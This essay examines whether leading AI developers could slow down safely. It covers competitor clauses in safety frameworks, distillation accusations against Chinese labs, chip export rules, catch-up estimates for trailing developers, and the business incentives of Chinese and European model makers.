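Some companies' safety frameworks take rivals' actions into account. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework lets the company reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and no comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lower safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

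Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework recommends its measures to the whole industry and says the company's own adoption may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. Anthropic's October 2024 policy had a clause much like OpenAI's. In February 2026, Anthropic separated the measures it would take regardless of its competitors from those it thought the whole industry should adopt. *Time* reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would delay development if it believed that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Under such a rule, a narrower lead leaves less room for caution, as in Armstrong's formula.

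A trailing developer can trigger OpenAI's clause without reaching the frontier. It only has to cross the same capability threshold, perhaps months after OpenAI did, and release its model without safeguards. If the model has open weights, anyone OpenAI turns away can use it instead, so OpenAI's restrictions provide less protection.

The logic holds for misuse but not for loss of control. If a criminal can get the same help from a free Chinese model, blocking the request in ChatGPT does little good. But if OpenAI's own agents might escape its control, another company's carelessness doesn't make those agents any safer. A clause that covered both risks would let a leading developer drop precautions that still worked because a trailing developer had weak safeguards.

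OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival limits how far it can lower its safeguards, but only relative to the rival's. If the rival's safeguards are very poor, OpenAI could lower its own a long way and still keep the promise. The main limit would then be the condition about severe harm, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition.

### What evidence would settle the question

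The most useful evidence of whether pressure makes a company less careful would be its internal schedules from before and after a rival's surprise release. They would show whether the company moved a launch forward, dropped tests or accepted a result it had earlier considered too risky. Public release dates can't show this, because nobody outside the company knows what it had planned. Outside evaluators with the same access as employees could collect this evidence without publishing trade secrets.

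Comparing how leading developers' testing periods change after different rivals' releases would help separate pressure from behind from pressure among the leaders. If trailing developers matter, testing periods should shrink after releases by Moonshot or DeepSeek, and shrink more when the lag is short. If only the leaders matter to one another, testing periods should shrink after releases by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but hardly change after releases by other developers. The comparison would have to account for other causes of faster testing, such as better automated tools.

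The competitor clauses could provide more direct evidence. OpenAI must announce any reduction in safeguards it makes under its clause, so outsiders could check which developer prompted the reduction and whether the risk concerned misuse or loss of control.

A new experiment could test the mechanism by randomly assigning players a small lead, a large lead or no rival, and making an accident hurt everyone. Adding a third player far behind would show whether people respond to all their rivals or only to the closest one. Another version could let the two leading players agree to slow down while the third kept going, the case in which trailing developers have the most influence in Armstrong's model.

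## Would trailing developers keep advancing if the leaders slowed?

If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google slowed down together, the time they gained would depend on how the developers behind them make progress. A developer that relies on its own research and chips would carry on as before, while one that mostly copies the leaders would slow down with them.

Followers learn from leaders in at least five ways. They read published research, train on the leaders' outputs (distillation), hire their staff, steal their secrets, and find out that something can be done. Only distillation has left enough evidence for even a rough estimate of its size.

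### Papers, staff, theft and proof that something works

In 2017, Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google, as Arbel and Tokson recount in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026).

Leaders can also help followers without publishing their methods. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it disclosed little about how it had built the model. But the release showed that the approach worked at scale, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Arbel and Tokson consider this the most significant recent case of knowledge spreading between developers. R1 may also owe something to distillation, though, because OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting o1's hidden reasoning. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives another example from biology, where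 a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release.

Epoch AI doubts that spillovers from the leaders could make up for a tenfold difference in compute. Even a developer that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept advancing. MiniMax and Z.ai also use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could copy the leaders' results.

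Hiring probably helps the leaders more than the followers. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who join American institutions stay there. Some people move from leaders to followers, for example from OpenAI to Mistral, but Epoch AI does not estimate how much these moves help the followers progress.

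There is even less evidence about theft. Arbel and Tokson mention at least one known breach in which an intruder took proprietary data from a major AI company, and they think that many companies couldn't keep out skilled state hackers. Stolen weights, unlike stolen ideas, would remove the lag at once, and a leader at half speed would take twice as long to regain its lead as it would at full speed. A slowdown therefore makes theft more valuable if the thief has enough chips to use the model.

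### The accusations of 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models on an industrial scale. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the three companies generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Most of the requests from MiniMax and Moonshot concerned coding and using software tools, which were then among Claude's main strengths.

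Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies bought access through resellers that spread the traffic over many accounts. Anthropic says it traced the accounts through internet addresses and request data, and that other companies had seen some of the same activity. It caught MiniMax while the campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic later accused Alibaba as well, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba illicitly distilled its models* gives the figures as 28.8 million exchanges and 25,000 fake accounts between April and June.

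DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax didn't immediately respond to requests for comment, Babu reported in *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic*. The Chinese government responded in July, after Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. A spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce said there was no evidence for the accusations, and pointed to the very short interval between the American and Chinese releases. The spokesperson also said many American companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026).

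At least one American company has trained a model on a Chinese model's outputs. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that Thinking Machines used outputs from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in an early stage of fine-tuning its own model, Inkling. This was lawful because Kimi K2.5 has open weights, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors. Kratsios himself called legitimate distillation vital to open innovation, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

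Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and the counts come from its own records, but other evidence also shows that distillation happens in China. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings and government documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). In one of the papers, from 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used them to improve an Alibaba model.

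### How much distillation contributes

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people who know how Chinese developers work disagreed, describing distillation as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Epoch AI tried to estimate how much compute distillation saves. Part of its evidence comes from DeepSeek, which trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on the outputs of its own R1 model. The largest of these, with 32 billion parameters, scored 72.6% on a set of competition mathematics problems and 62.1% on graduate-level science questions, compared with R1's 79.8% and 71.5%. The smallest, with 1.5 billion, scored 28.9% and 33.8%. Reaching these scores on the science questions took several times less pretraining compute with distillation than without it, and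 the saving was over a hundredfold on another mathematics test.

Those savings apply to particular tests, and savings across a broader range of skills appear smaller. Olmo 3, an American open model whose developers used distillation, beat similar models after training on a sixth as much text. Epoch AI treats this as an upper bound on the benefit of distillation, since Olmo 3 had other improvements too. It guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed for a broad range of skills by a factor of several, which would narrow a tenfold gap in compute but not close it.

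In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, estimated how useful the exchanges in Anthropic's February report were. If each exchange produced 10,000 to 25,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), MiniMax and Moonshot collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had 20 billion, so that much data could improve a model noticeably. Lambert thought DeepSeek's share would have a negligible effect. The token count alone doesn't establish this, because DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to almost 4 billion tokens at the top of his range, about as much as other researchers have needed to distil R1. But DeepSeek's requests were spread over several unrelated tasks.

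In August, Lambert argued in *How distillation is used today* that distillation matters less than it used to. Another model's answers are most useful early in fine-tuning, when a developer's model learns by imitating examples. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts at tasks. Another model's answers can't replace those attempts, and reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's final performance. Lambert expects distillation to help most when a developer enters a field where the leaders are far ahead, such as research-level physics.

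He also thinks Fable 5 probably came too late to play a part in Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, only 37 days before Moonshot announced Kimi K3. This casts doubt on Kratsios's specific charge, but Moonshot could still have learned from older Claude models. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls the model "somewhat distilled" and attributes many of its gains to its size.

Recent events suggest some developers still rely on distillation. In October, Anthropic made it harder for users to extract a model's reasoning by altering the conversation history (Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, 2026). Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model. A person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese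 AI model development* (2026).

Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing distillation for good would be only a temporary setback. Independent companies would suffer most, while large ones such as ByteDance and Xiaomi have plenty of their own data. This is plausible if distillation mainly saves compute. If a developer's effective compute (its chips multiplied by how efficiently it uses them) grows tenfold a year and distillation triples it, losing distillation would set the developer back once, by the 5.7 months it takes effective compute to triple. Afterwards, the developer would advance at its old pace. The loss would slow it permanently only if it kept needing the leaders for things it couldn't work out itself.

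### What followers supply themselves

Chinese developers have come up with many techniques themselves. DeepSeek invented multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs to process long texts, and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that uses less compute. Arbel and Tokson cite reports that Meta set up "war rooms" to reverse-engineer DeepSeek's techniques after it released R1.

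Research notes on Kimi K3, posted on Hugging Face, list several changes that Moonshot made to the standard design, including a new form of attention, the mechanism a model uses to relate one part of a text to another. Moonshot also trained nine specialist models by reinforcement learning and distilled them into one, and a developer that can distill strong models of its own has less need to distill Claude.

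Z.ai released GLM-5.4 on 23 November, while GLM-5.5 was still delayed. GLM-5.4 has 750 billion parameters, and Z.ai says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion. If outside tests confirm this, the design would partly make up for Z.ai's shortage of chips.

Epoch AI is still sceptical that followers can out-invent the leaders. Scarce compute gives followers a reason to try risky ideas for using it more efficiently, but most ideas need large experiments to show whether they work. OpenAI and Google, which had the most compute, produced many of the biggest advances, including the transformer and reasoning models.

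Followers can also learn from each other. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* points out that anyone can use Kimi K3's published weights to study, fine-tune or distil the model. Three days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Alibaba introduced an early version of a model with 2.4 trillion parameters. If the American leaders slowed down, Chinese developers could still copy one another's methods.

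### Compute and money

The American advantage is largest in compute. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's figures, and OpenAI spent even more. This comparison leaves out Alibaba and ByteDance, which have far more money than those two start-ups.

Money alone wouldn't solve Chinese developers' shortage of computing power. Huawei makes only a few per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. Anthropic explains that Chinese chipmakers can't get the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced circuits, and can't mass-produce the fast memory that AI chips need. In February, Z.ai publicly appealed for help with a shortage of computing power, Lv and Zhang reported in *Chinese AI Startups MiniMax, DeepSeek, Moonshot Face Distillation Accusations*. Z.ai's head, Tang Jie, has said the gap with America may be widening.

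Chinese developers make up part of the shortfall with American chips that they obtain despite export restrictions or rent abroad. Anthropic cites US government and media reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on chips banned from sale to China. The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3* reports Kratsios's claim that Moonshot used restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand.

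A US rule that took effect on 19 November targets the rented chips. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, presents it as a way to stop companies getting around the limits on shipping chips to China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main provisions:

- Advanced chips need a licence if a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China.
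- Shipments of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence, with an exception for American-owned buyers.
- Chip factories have fewer ways to show that a chip from an unapproved designer falls outside the controls.

Sources told The Business Times that Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects that to become 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. The licence rule could also push GLM-5.5 into 2027. The hourly rental price of an Nvidia B300 chip had already fallen from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, when Asian data centres were looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones. But other things affect rental prices too, and the rule's effect depends on enforcement, so it's too early to say how much overseas computing power Chinese developers will lose.

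Europe's main constraint is money. Its developers can buy American chips, but a typical national AI project has less than a hundredth of what the biggest American technology companies are spending. Any European developer would need far more investment or a large gain in efficiency to take advantage of an American slowdown.

The Gulf states have money but need American permission to buy the chips. The November rule restores licence requirements for a group of countries that includes the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. If the US government supported a slowdown, it could deny a Gulf developer the chips it would need to continue at full speed.

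Epoch AI thinks the compute gap between America and China has stayed roughly constant, which would explain why the capability lag has too. It expects little narrowing over the next two or three years. Smuggling, cloud rental and domestic production make its longer-term forecast much less certain.

### A four-month lag and a leader at half speed

Take a follower that is four months behind, and suppose that the leader halves its speed. Measure progress in months at the old pace.

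When the leader slows to half speed, a fully independent follower still makes one month of progress every month. It gains half a month on the leader each month, so it closes a four-month gap in eight months. If half of the follower's progress is independent and half moves at the leader's pace, its speed falls to $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$. It then gains a quarter of a month each month and catches up in 16 months. A follower that depends wholly on the leader also drops to half speed and never catches up.

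For a lag of $L$ months and a dependent share $d$, the time to catch up is

$$T=\frac{2L}{1-d}.$$

The formula assumes that the leader's slowdown affects the follower immediately. In practice, a follower copies work the leader did some time ago. If copying takes four months, the follower keeps up its old pace for four months while it absorbs the leader's earlier, faster progress. In that time the follower advances by four months and the leader by two, which cuts the gap from four months to two. The half-dependent follower then slows to a speed of 0.75 and needs another eight months to catch up, or 12 in total.

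| Share of progress that depends on the leader | Time to catch up if copying is immediate | Time to catch up if copying takes four months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | 8 months |
| A quarter | 10.7 months | 9.3 months |
| Half | 16 months | 12 months |
| Three-quarters | 32 months | 20 months |
| All | Never | Never |

The delay matters most for followers that depend heavily on the leaders, and the case for slowing down without a treaty relies on these followers. Even a follower that copies everything halves the capability gap before it slows down, although it still reaches each level of capability four months after the leader.

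Neither end of the table fits the Chinese developers well. Their inventions and heavy spending on experiments are hard to reconcile with total dependence, and Z.ai's delay is hard to reconcile with complete independence. The evidence isn't enough to choose among the rows in between, and the right row probably differs between companies, with ByteDance nearer the top than MiniMax.

Access to chips could matter more than any of this. If Moonshot took twice as long between releases, and each release brought as much progress as before, its speed would halve. It would then gain nothing on a leader that had also slowed to half speed, even if none of Moonshot's progress came from copying. But the interval would double only if Moonshot lost all its overseas computing power, and Moonshot might make larger advances with each release if it had longer to prepare them.

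### After the follower draws level

Catching up is easier than overtaking, because a developer at the frontier has nobody ahead of it to copy. Once it caught up, the half-dependent follower in the example would have only its own research, which moves at half the old pace. The leader is moving at that speed too, so the two would stay level. A follower pulls ahead only if its independent speed, $1-d$, is greater than the leader's reduced speed. A follower that was three-quarters independent would gain a quarter of a month on the leader every month, and a fully independent one would gain half a month.

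Lambert argues that a model distilled from another can surpass its teacher. Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet model was once better than the larger Opus, and he attributes much of that to good distillation from Opus. Developers can produce a better model than the original by carefully selecting the teacher's answers and then training the student further. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers, however, worried that developers who distil too much would stop innovating and have to wait for other people's breakthroughs.

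The former leader would still have far more compute, and it could study the new frontier model, in detail if the weights were open. It could also return to full speed, but this would take time to have an effect. If a new model takes three months to train, a leader facing a fully independent follower must decide by the fifth month of the slowdown whether to speed up again, because the follower will draw level in the eighth. If the follower is half-dependent and copies immediately, the leader has until month 13 to decide. To use that extra time safely, the leader would need to know how dependent its rival is and to learn early about the rival's unreleased models.

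### When AI does the research

In the example, a company chooses how fast it advances, but AI models now do part of the research. In April, Epoch AI described the resulting gains as perhaps noticeable but not yet "game-changing". It expected the gains to grow and to widen the gap between leading and trailing developers even if the difference in compute stayed the same, because the leaders have better models and can run more copies of them.

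Suppose that AI doubles the leader's research speed, while the follower's weaker models raise its speed by 50%. A four-month lag then equals eight months of unassisted work. If the leader halves its speed, perhaps by giving up AI assistance, it advances at the unassisted speed and the follower at 1.5 times that speed. A fully independent follower would need 16 months to catch up, twice as long as if the leader halved its speed when neither developer had AI assistance.

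That extra time depends on the follower having worse tools. If it can rent the leader's best public models for its own research, its speed rises to 2 and it catches up in eight months again. A leader that stopped using its newest model for research but kept selling access to it would give followers this advantage. Anthropic says Chinese developers already use American models in their research.

Arbel and Tokson doubt that AI-assisted research would give anyone a lasting lead. They expect diminishing returns, with hardware and electricity as the eventual limits, so followers would catch up soon after their own models became good enough to speed up research. If returns don't diminish, a lag of a few months could turn into a very large gap in capability. A leader that slowed just before its models could speed up research would then be giving up the most valuable part of its lead, and a follower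 that reached that stage first could be hard to catch.

### Measuring what a follower owes to the leaders

*America First* proposed estimating how much of each foreign release derives from American models. Some clues are easy to find, such as DeepSeek's V3 repeatedly identifying itself as ChatGPT and other Chinese models sometimes claiming to be Claude. Lambert explains that models pick up such phrases when they learn to imitate text. The phrases suggest that the training data included a leader's outputs, but they don't show how much worse the model would have been without those outputs.

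Researchers could directly test how much trailing developers gain from the leaders' outputs by training the same model twice with the same compute, once with those outputs and once without. They could then use the Epoch Capabilities Index to convert the difference in scores into months of progress. The developers are best placed to run this test but have little reason to publish the result. Outside researchers could run a smaller version by fine-tuning an open-weight model both ways.

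The restrictions of autumn 2026 offer another way to test how much distillation matters. Anthropic tightened its safeguards in October and the chip rule followed in November, so a simple before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects. But Anthropic's records show which skills each company was trying to copy. If distillation matters a lot, MiniMax's progress should slow most in coding and tool use, and independent companies should slow more than ByteDance. A chip shortage would slow progress in all skills.

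That comparison would measure only the effect of distillation. The leaders would have to actually slow down before anyone could tell how much trailing developers gain from seeing a leader prove that something works.

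## What restraint would cost developers in China, Europe and elsewhere

A trailing developer that could keep advancing through a slowdown might still accept limits if it would lose little by them or if its government insisted. Whether it would accept them depends on how it earns money or wins support, what it would gain if the leaders slowed, what it would lose by slowing down too, and how far its government can direct it. These factors vary as much among Chinese developers as they do between Chinese and European ones.

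### Chinese start-ups

DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax have no large older business to fund them. They sell access to their models, mainly through an *API*, an interface that lets a customer's software send requests to a model. Customers pay by the token. Z.ai listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, so it has to publish accounts. Its revenue in the first half of the year was 954 million yuan ($142 million), five times as much as a year earlier, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Model Firm Z.ai’s API Sales Surge in First Half*. It still spent 2.2 times its revenue on research and development.

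Growth has since been very fast. AIX财经's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026) estimates that Z.ai took in about 900 million yuan in August alone, nearly as much as in the whole first half. Moonshot is smaller, but its annualised revenue (a month's revenue multiplied by 12) rose from about $200 million in April to $300 million in June, NDTV reports. In July it raised $3.5 billion at a $35 billion valuation, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026) (the headline is in Singapore dollars). That valuation is about 117 times its annualised revenue, which makes sense only if investors expect several more years of rapid growth.

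These companies would gain from a slowdown by the leaders, because customers pay more for a model that is close to the best. Z.ai's chairman, Liu Debing, expects the price of any given level of intelligence to keep falling, but thinks a model that can do something new can still command a high price (吕倩 (Lü Qian, 2026), *期内亏损收窄，智谱强调收入构成转变并回应算力储备与行业竞争*). Z.ai's own prices fit this. Its average API price roughly doubled between January and August while use of its platform grew more than fortyfold (李佳 (Li Jia), *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%，开放平台及API收入暴增2736%*).

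Slowing down alone would cost a Chinese developer business, mostly because of other Chinese developers. Gul gives two examples from OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can easily switch between models. Meituan's LongCat 2.0, released in June, was among the three most used models by the end of that month. Xiaomi entered the field in 2025, and within a year its models handled nearly a fifth of the marketplace's traffic. If Moonshot waited six months for safety reasons, many of its customers would probably switch to another company in Beijing or Hangzhou before returning to an American one. According to 腾讯财经's *超额融资35亿美元，月之暗面逼近500亿估值*, Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, is hurrying to list the company because the opportunity after a breakthrough closes sooner than most people expect.

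Most of these companies could survive a pause, though. In July, Z.ai raised HK$31.4 billion (about 27 billion yuan) from new shares. Its adjusted loss in the first half was 1.96 billion yuan, so the new money would cover almost seven years of losses at that rate. Its costs will rise as it trains a larger model, but a pause would hold them down. DeepSeek has even more cash. A slowdown would therefore reduce these companies' growth and market value well before it threatened to bankrupt them.

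Developers have motives besides money. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, repeatedly told investors in May that he remained committed to building artificial general intelligence. A limit on capabilities would defeat the purpose of the company for a founder with that goal, even if it were good for profits.

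### Why followers charge little and publish their weights

In January 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored the same on the Intelligence Index, but Kimi cost $1.20 per million tokens and GPT-5.2 cost $4.81. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, attributes the low prices partly to Chinese customers' reluctance to pay for software. Government support also contributes. Three Chinese regions have offered to cut data centres' electricity bills by up to half, and the state subsidises some customers' use of models.

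Price competition has continued as models have grown larger, as Chang (2026) notes in *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a third less than for Kimi K3, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026). Customers who want the best model will buy it from a leader, so followers have to offer everyone else a lower price or something the leaders don't sell.

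Releasing open weights can attract customers who would not otherwise use a developer's models. A bank that refuses to send data to a Chinese company, for example, can run a Chinese model on its own servers. Open release also makes a new developer better known, which helps it recruit staff and raise money, and it lets other people improve the model. Alibaba's Qwen models had over 3 billion downloads in six months, compared with 418 million for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's, according to Hugging Face figures in *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (Zhang, 2026). Automated systems account for many such downloads, so the figures overstate the number of users, but Qwen's lead is very large.

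The drawback is that other companies can sell the same model. Suppose that opening a model multiplies its total paid use by $m$, and that the developer keeps a share $s$ of that use. If its price and margin stay the same, opening the model raises its profit only when

$$s\,m > 1.$$

If a developer releases its weights and keeps 30% of the use, total use must grow to more than 3.3 times what it would have been with closed weights for the developer to gain use. Competition from other hosts also tends to push the price down. Consistent with this, *Moonshot chases $50bn valuation with a double raise* (Dina, 2026) describes open-weight AI as a loss-making business.

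A developer that lacks chips loses less business by releasing its model openly. NDTV reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers less than two days after launching Kimi K3 because its servers were nearly full. If a new customer then ran Kimi K3 on another company's servers, Moonshot lost nothing, because it couldn't have served that customer anyway. By making compute scarce, American chip controls may therefore have encouraged the open Chinese models that worry American officials.

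### Large Chinese companies and the return to closed weights

Alibaba earns most of its money from e-commerce and cloud computing, and ByteDance from advertising. Both can pay for AI research with profits from these businesses, and neither would be in danger if AI sales grew more slowly. Alibaba also earns money when customers run any AI model on its cloud, including a rival's.

Alibaba has gone back and forth on whether to publish the weights of its flagship models. It kept Qwen3-Max closed in 2025, then said in August 2026 that it would publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max within about a week (Zhang, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models, lowering costs for global developers*, 2026). On 16 November, it launched its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, and kept the weights closed. It will still publish smaller versions of Qwen4 (Bloomberg, *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to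 US Rivals*, 2026), which is roughly what OpenAI and Google do.

In November, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports. Alibaba released Qwen4-Max without open weights. Kimi K3.1 scored 67.2 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, and Qwen4-Max scored 48.5, according to Stan's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026). The open model was stronger, at least on that test, which doesn't fit neatly with what one might expect, that developers will close their models as they approach the frontier because a better model is worth more to its owner.

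Qwen4-Max, whose weights are closed, costs $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, a quarter less than Qwen3.8-Max cost foreign customers, so Alibaba didn't use the closed weights to raise its price either. It more likely closed them because it has a large cloud business that can serve the demand, which makes every customer who runs Qwen elsewhere a lost sale. Moonshot doesn't have enough chips to serve its own demand, though it may close its weights too if it gets them. An agreement that restricted the publication of weights would therefore hurt Moonshot more than Alibaba, even if their models were equally capable.

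Foreign customers and courts give other countries some influence over the large companies. Gul recounts that ByteDance paused the worldwide release of its video generator, Seedance, after American film studios threatened to sue. A company with most of its business at home would have had less reason to pause.

Huawei is unusual because it sells AI chips as well as training models. American export controls keep its strongest competitor, Nvidia, out of much of the Chinese market. Z.ai says it now serves its models from domestic chips on a scale of 100,000 processors, and Meituan trained LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese hardware. If Beijing accepted limits on frontier AI in exchange for American chips, Huawei could lose some of these customers to Nvidia. It would lose less if the limits left the export controls in place.

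### Beijing's aims

The Chinese government wants wide use of AI, less dependence on foreign technology, and continued control by the Communist Party. Luong traces all three goals to a 2017 AI plan. The "AI+" initiative of August 2025 made adoption the organising principle and set targets for industry, science and public services.

Adoption is the aim most compatible with a limit on frontier models. A factory in Guangdong can inspect its products with a small vision model trained on pictures of its production line, and it gains little from a model that can do original mathematics. Luong argues that such factories will give China an advantage in industrial data whether or not it has the best general model. If that's right, China could hold back at the frontier for a few years and still get most of the economic benefits it says it wants.

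Self-reliance is harder to reconcile with an agreement, because any deal that relied on the United States to ration or monitor advanced chips would confirm the dependence that Beijing is trying to end. The government has accepted that self-reliance slows China down in the short run, since domestic chips are weaker. It might accept a slower frontier too, but probably not if Washington could impose and lift the limits at will.

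The Chinese government's aim of control is, in principle, a reason to support limits, and the *Qiushi* essay of November shows that the Party's theorists take loss of control seriously. But that aim conflicts with open weights, because a Chinese regulator can order Moonshot to withdraw an API but can't remove Kimi K3.1 Pro from servers abroad. Open release has nevertheless helped the government's other aims so much that the number of open Chinese models in Epoch AI's database rose from 32 in 2022 to 337 in 2025.

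The state also now owns more of the industry. DeepSeek raised 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) in its second funding round, in October. State investors supplied 27% of it, up from 2% of the first round, according to figures from The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*, cited in 毕伟豪 (Bi Weihao, 2026), *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光*. China's national AI fund invested 1 billion yuan in each round. The increase came mainly from state-owned telephone companies, brokers and an insurer, which invested between 2 and 8 billion yuan each. Private companies such as Tencent and the battery maker CATL were still the largest backers.

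Liang led DeepSeek's first funding round himself to keep control of the company, and the state's money is spread over many institutions, so these stakes do not amount to state control. But those institutions now own shares that would lose value if DeepSeek slowed down, which gives parts of the state a financial interest in speed.

The Chinese government has power over developers because it can refuse them permission to list abroad, withhold computing power and block their products. In November 2020 it stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's payments affiliate, two days before trading was due to begin. The following April it fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market position. No American or European government has recently acted so abruptly against its technology companies.

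China has dozens of developers, and local governments compete to attract them. The regions that offered cheap electricity ended up with data centres running at 20 to 30% of capacity, which suggests that central plans don't always govern local spending. Beijing could almost certainly stop a given company from releasing a particular model, but stopping every developer from training such a model, including on rented servers abroad, would take much closer supervision than it has exercised so far.

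A rule from Beijing might be the least costly form of restraint for the start-ups. A company that slows down alone loses customers to its competitors, but if they all slow down together, each keeps roughly its present share of the Chinese market.

### Mistral and the European rules

Mistral offers customers independence from American suppliers. It runs models on customers' own servers, adapts them to particular businesses, and increasingly rents out computing power. The French armed forces are among its customers. According to the *Financial Times*, Mistral's annualised revenue had passed $400 million by February 2026. That was more than Moonshot's at the time.

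Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, in a round that was led by the Dutch chip-machine maker ASML and valued Mistral at €11.7 billion. In March 2026, it borrowed $830 million to equip a data centre near Paris with 13,800 Nvidia chips. These sums are large for Europe, but DeepSeek raised several times as much in a single round.

Mistral has tried to limit what the European Union requires of it without rejecting the rules outright. In 2023 it lobbied against binding obligations for makers of general-purpose models. In July 2025 its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, signed an open letter asking the EU to delay parts of the AI Act by two years. That same month, Mistral signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Mistral can point to the code to reassure cautious customers, while a delay would have spared it compliance costs that a company like Google can absorb more easily.

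If the leaders slowed, Mistral would gain less than Moonshot would. Mistral's customers choose it because it is European, and many would stay even if it remained a year behind. A smaller gap would still help it win business from companies that prefer a European supplier but don't want to give up much quality.

Slowing down would cost it little for now, because its models are below the $10^{26}$ operations that California's law uses to define the frontier. That could soon change. If each of the 13,800 chips can perform about $2.5\times10^{15}$ operations a second, and a training run uses 40% of that, the new data centre needs

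$$\frac{10^{26}}{13{,}800 \times 2.5\times10^{15} \times 0.4} \approx 7.2\times10^{6}\ \text{seconds},$$

or 12 weeks, to reach the threshold. Mistral will need most of those chips for customers, so it may never devote all of them to one model. But a limit fixed at today's threshold would restrict a company that can nearly afford to cross it.

European governments can steer Mistral through law and through what they choose to buy. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover on developers of general-purpose models. Using such powers against the only European company with a chance of keeping up with the frontier would be politically difficult, especially for France.

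### What restricted access to Mythos changed

Until April 2026, a hospital in Lyon could usually buy the best American model as soon as one in Boston could. The case for a national developer rested on language, privacy, jobs and the possibility that access might one day end. Anthropic then gave Claude Mythos Preview only to organisations it had chosen, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had a similar model. All the launch partners it named were based in the United States. Many of them make software used worldwide, so people in other countries benefited from the fixes, but a foreign bank with its own code had to wait for access.

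The American order of 12 June, which cut off foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, added the worry that a foreign customer could meet Anthropic's security conditions and still lose access because of its nationality. In April, a company rather than a government had decided who was safe to serve.

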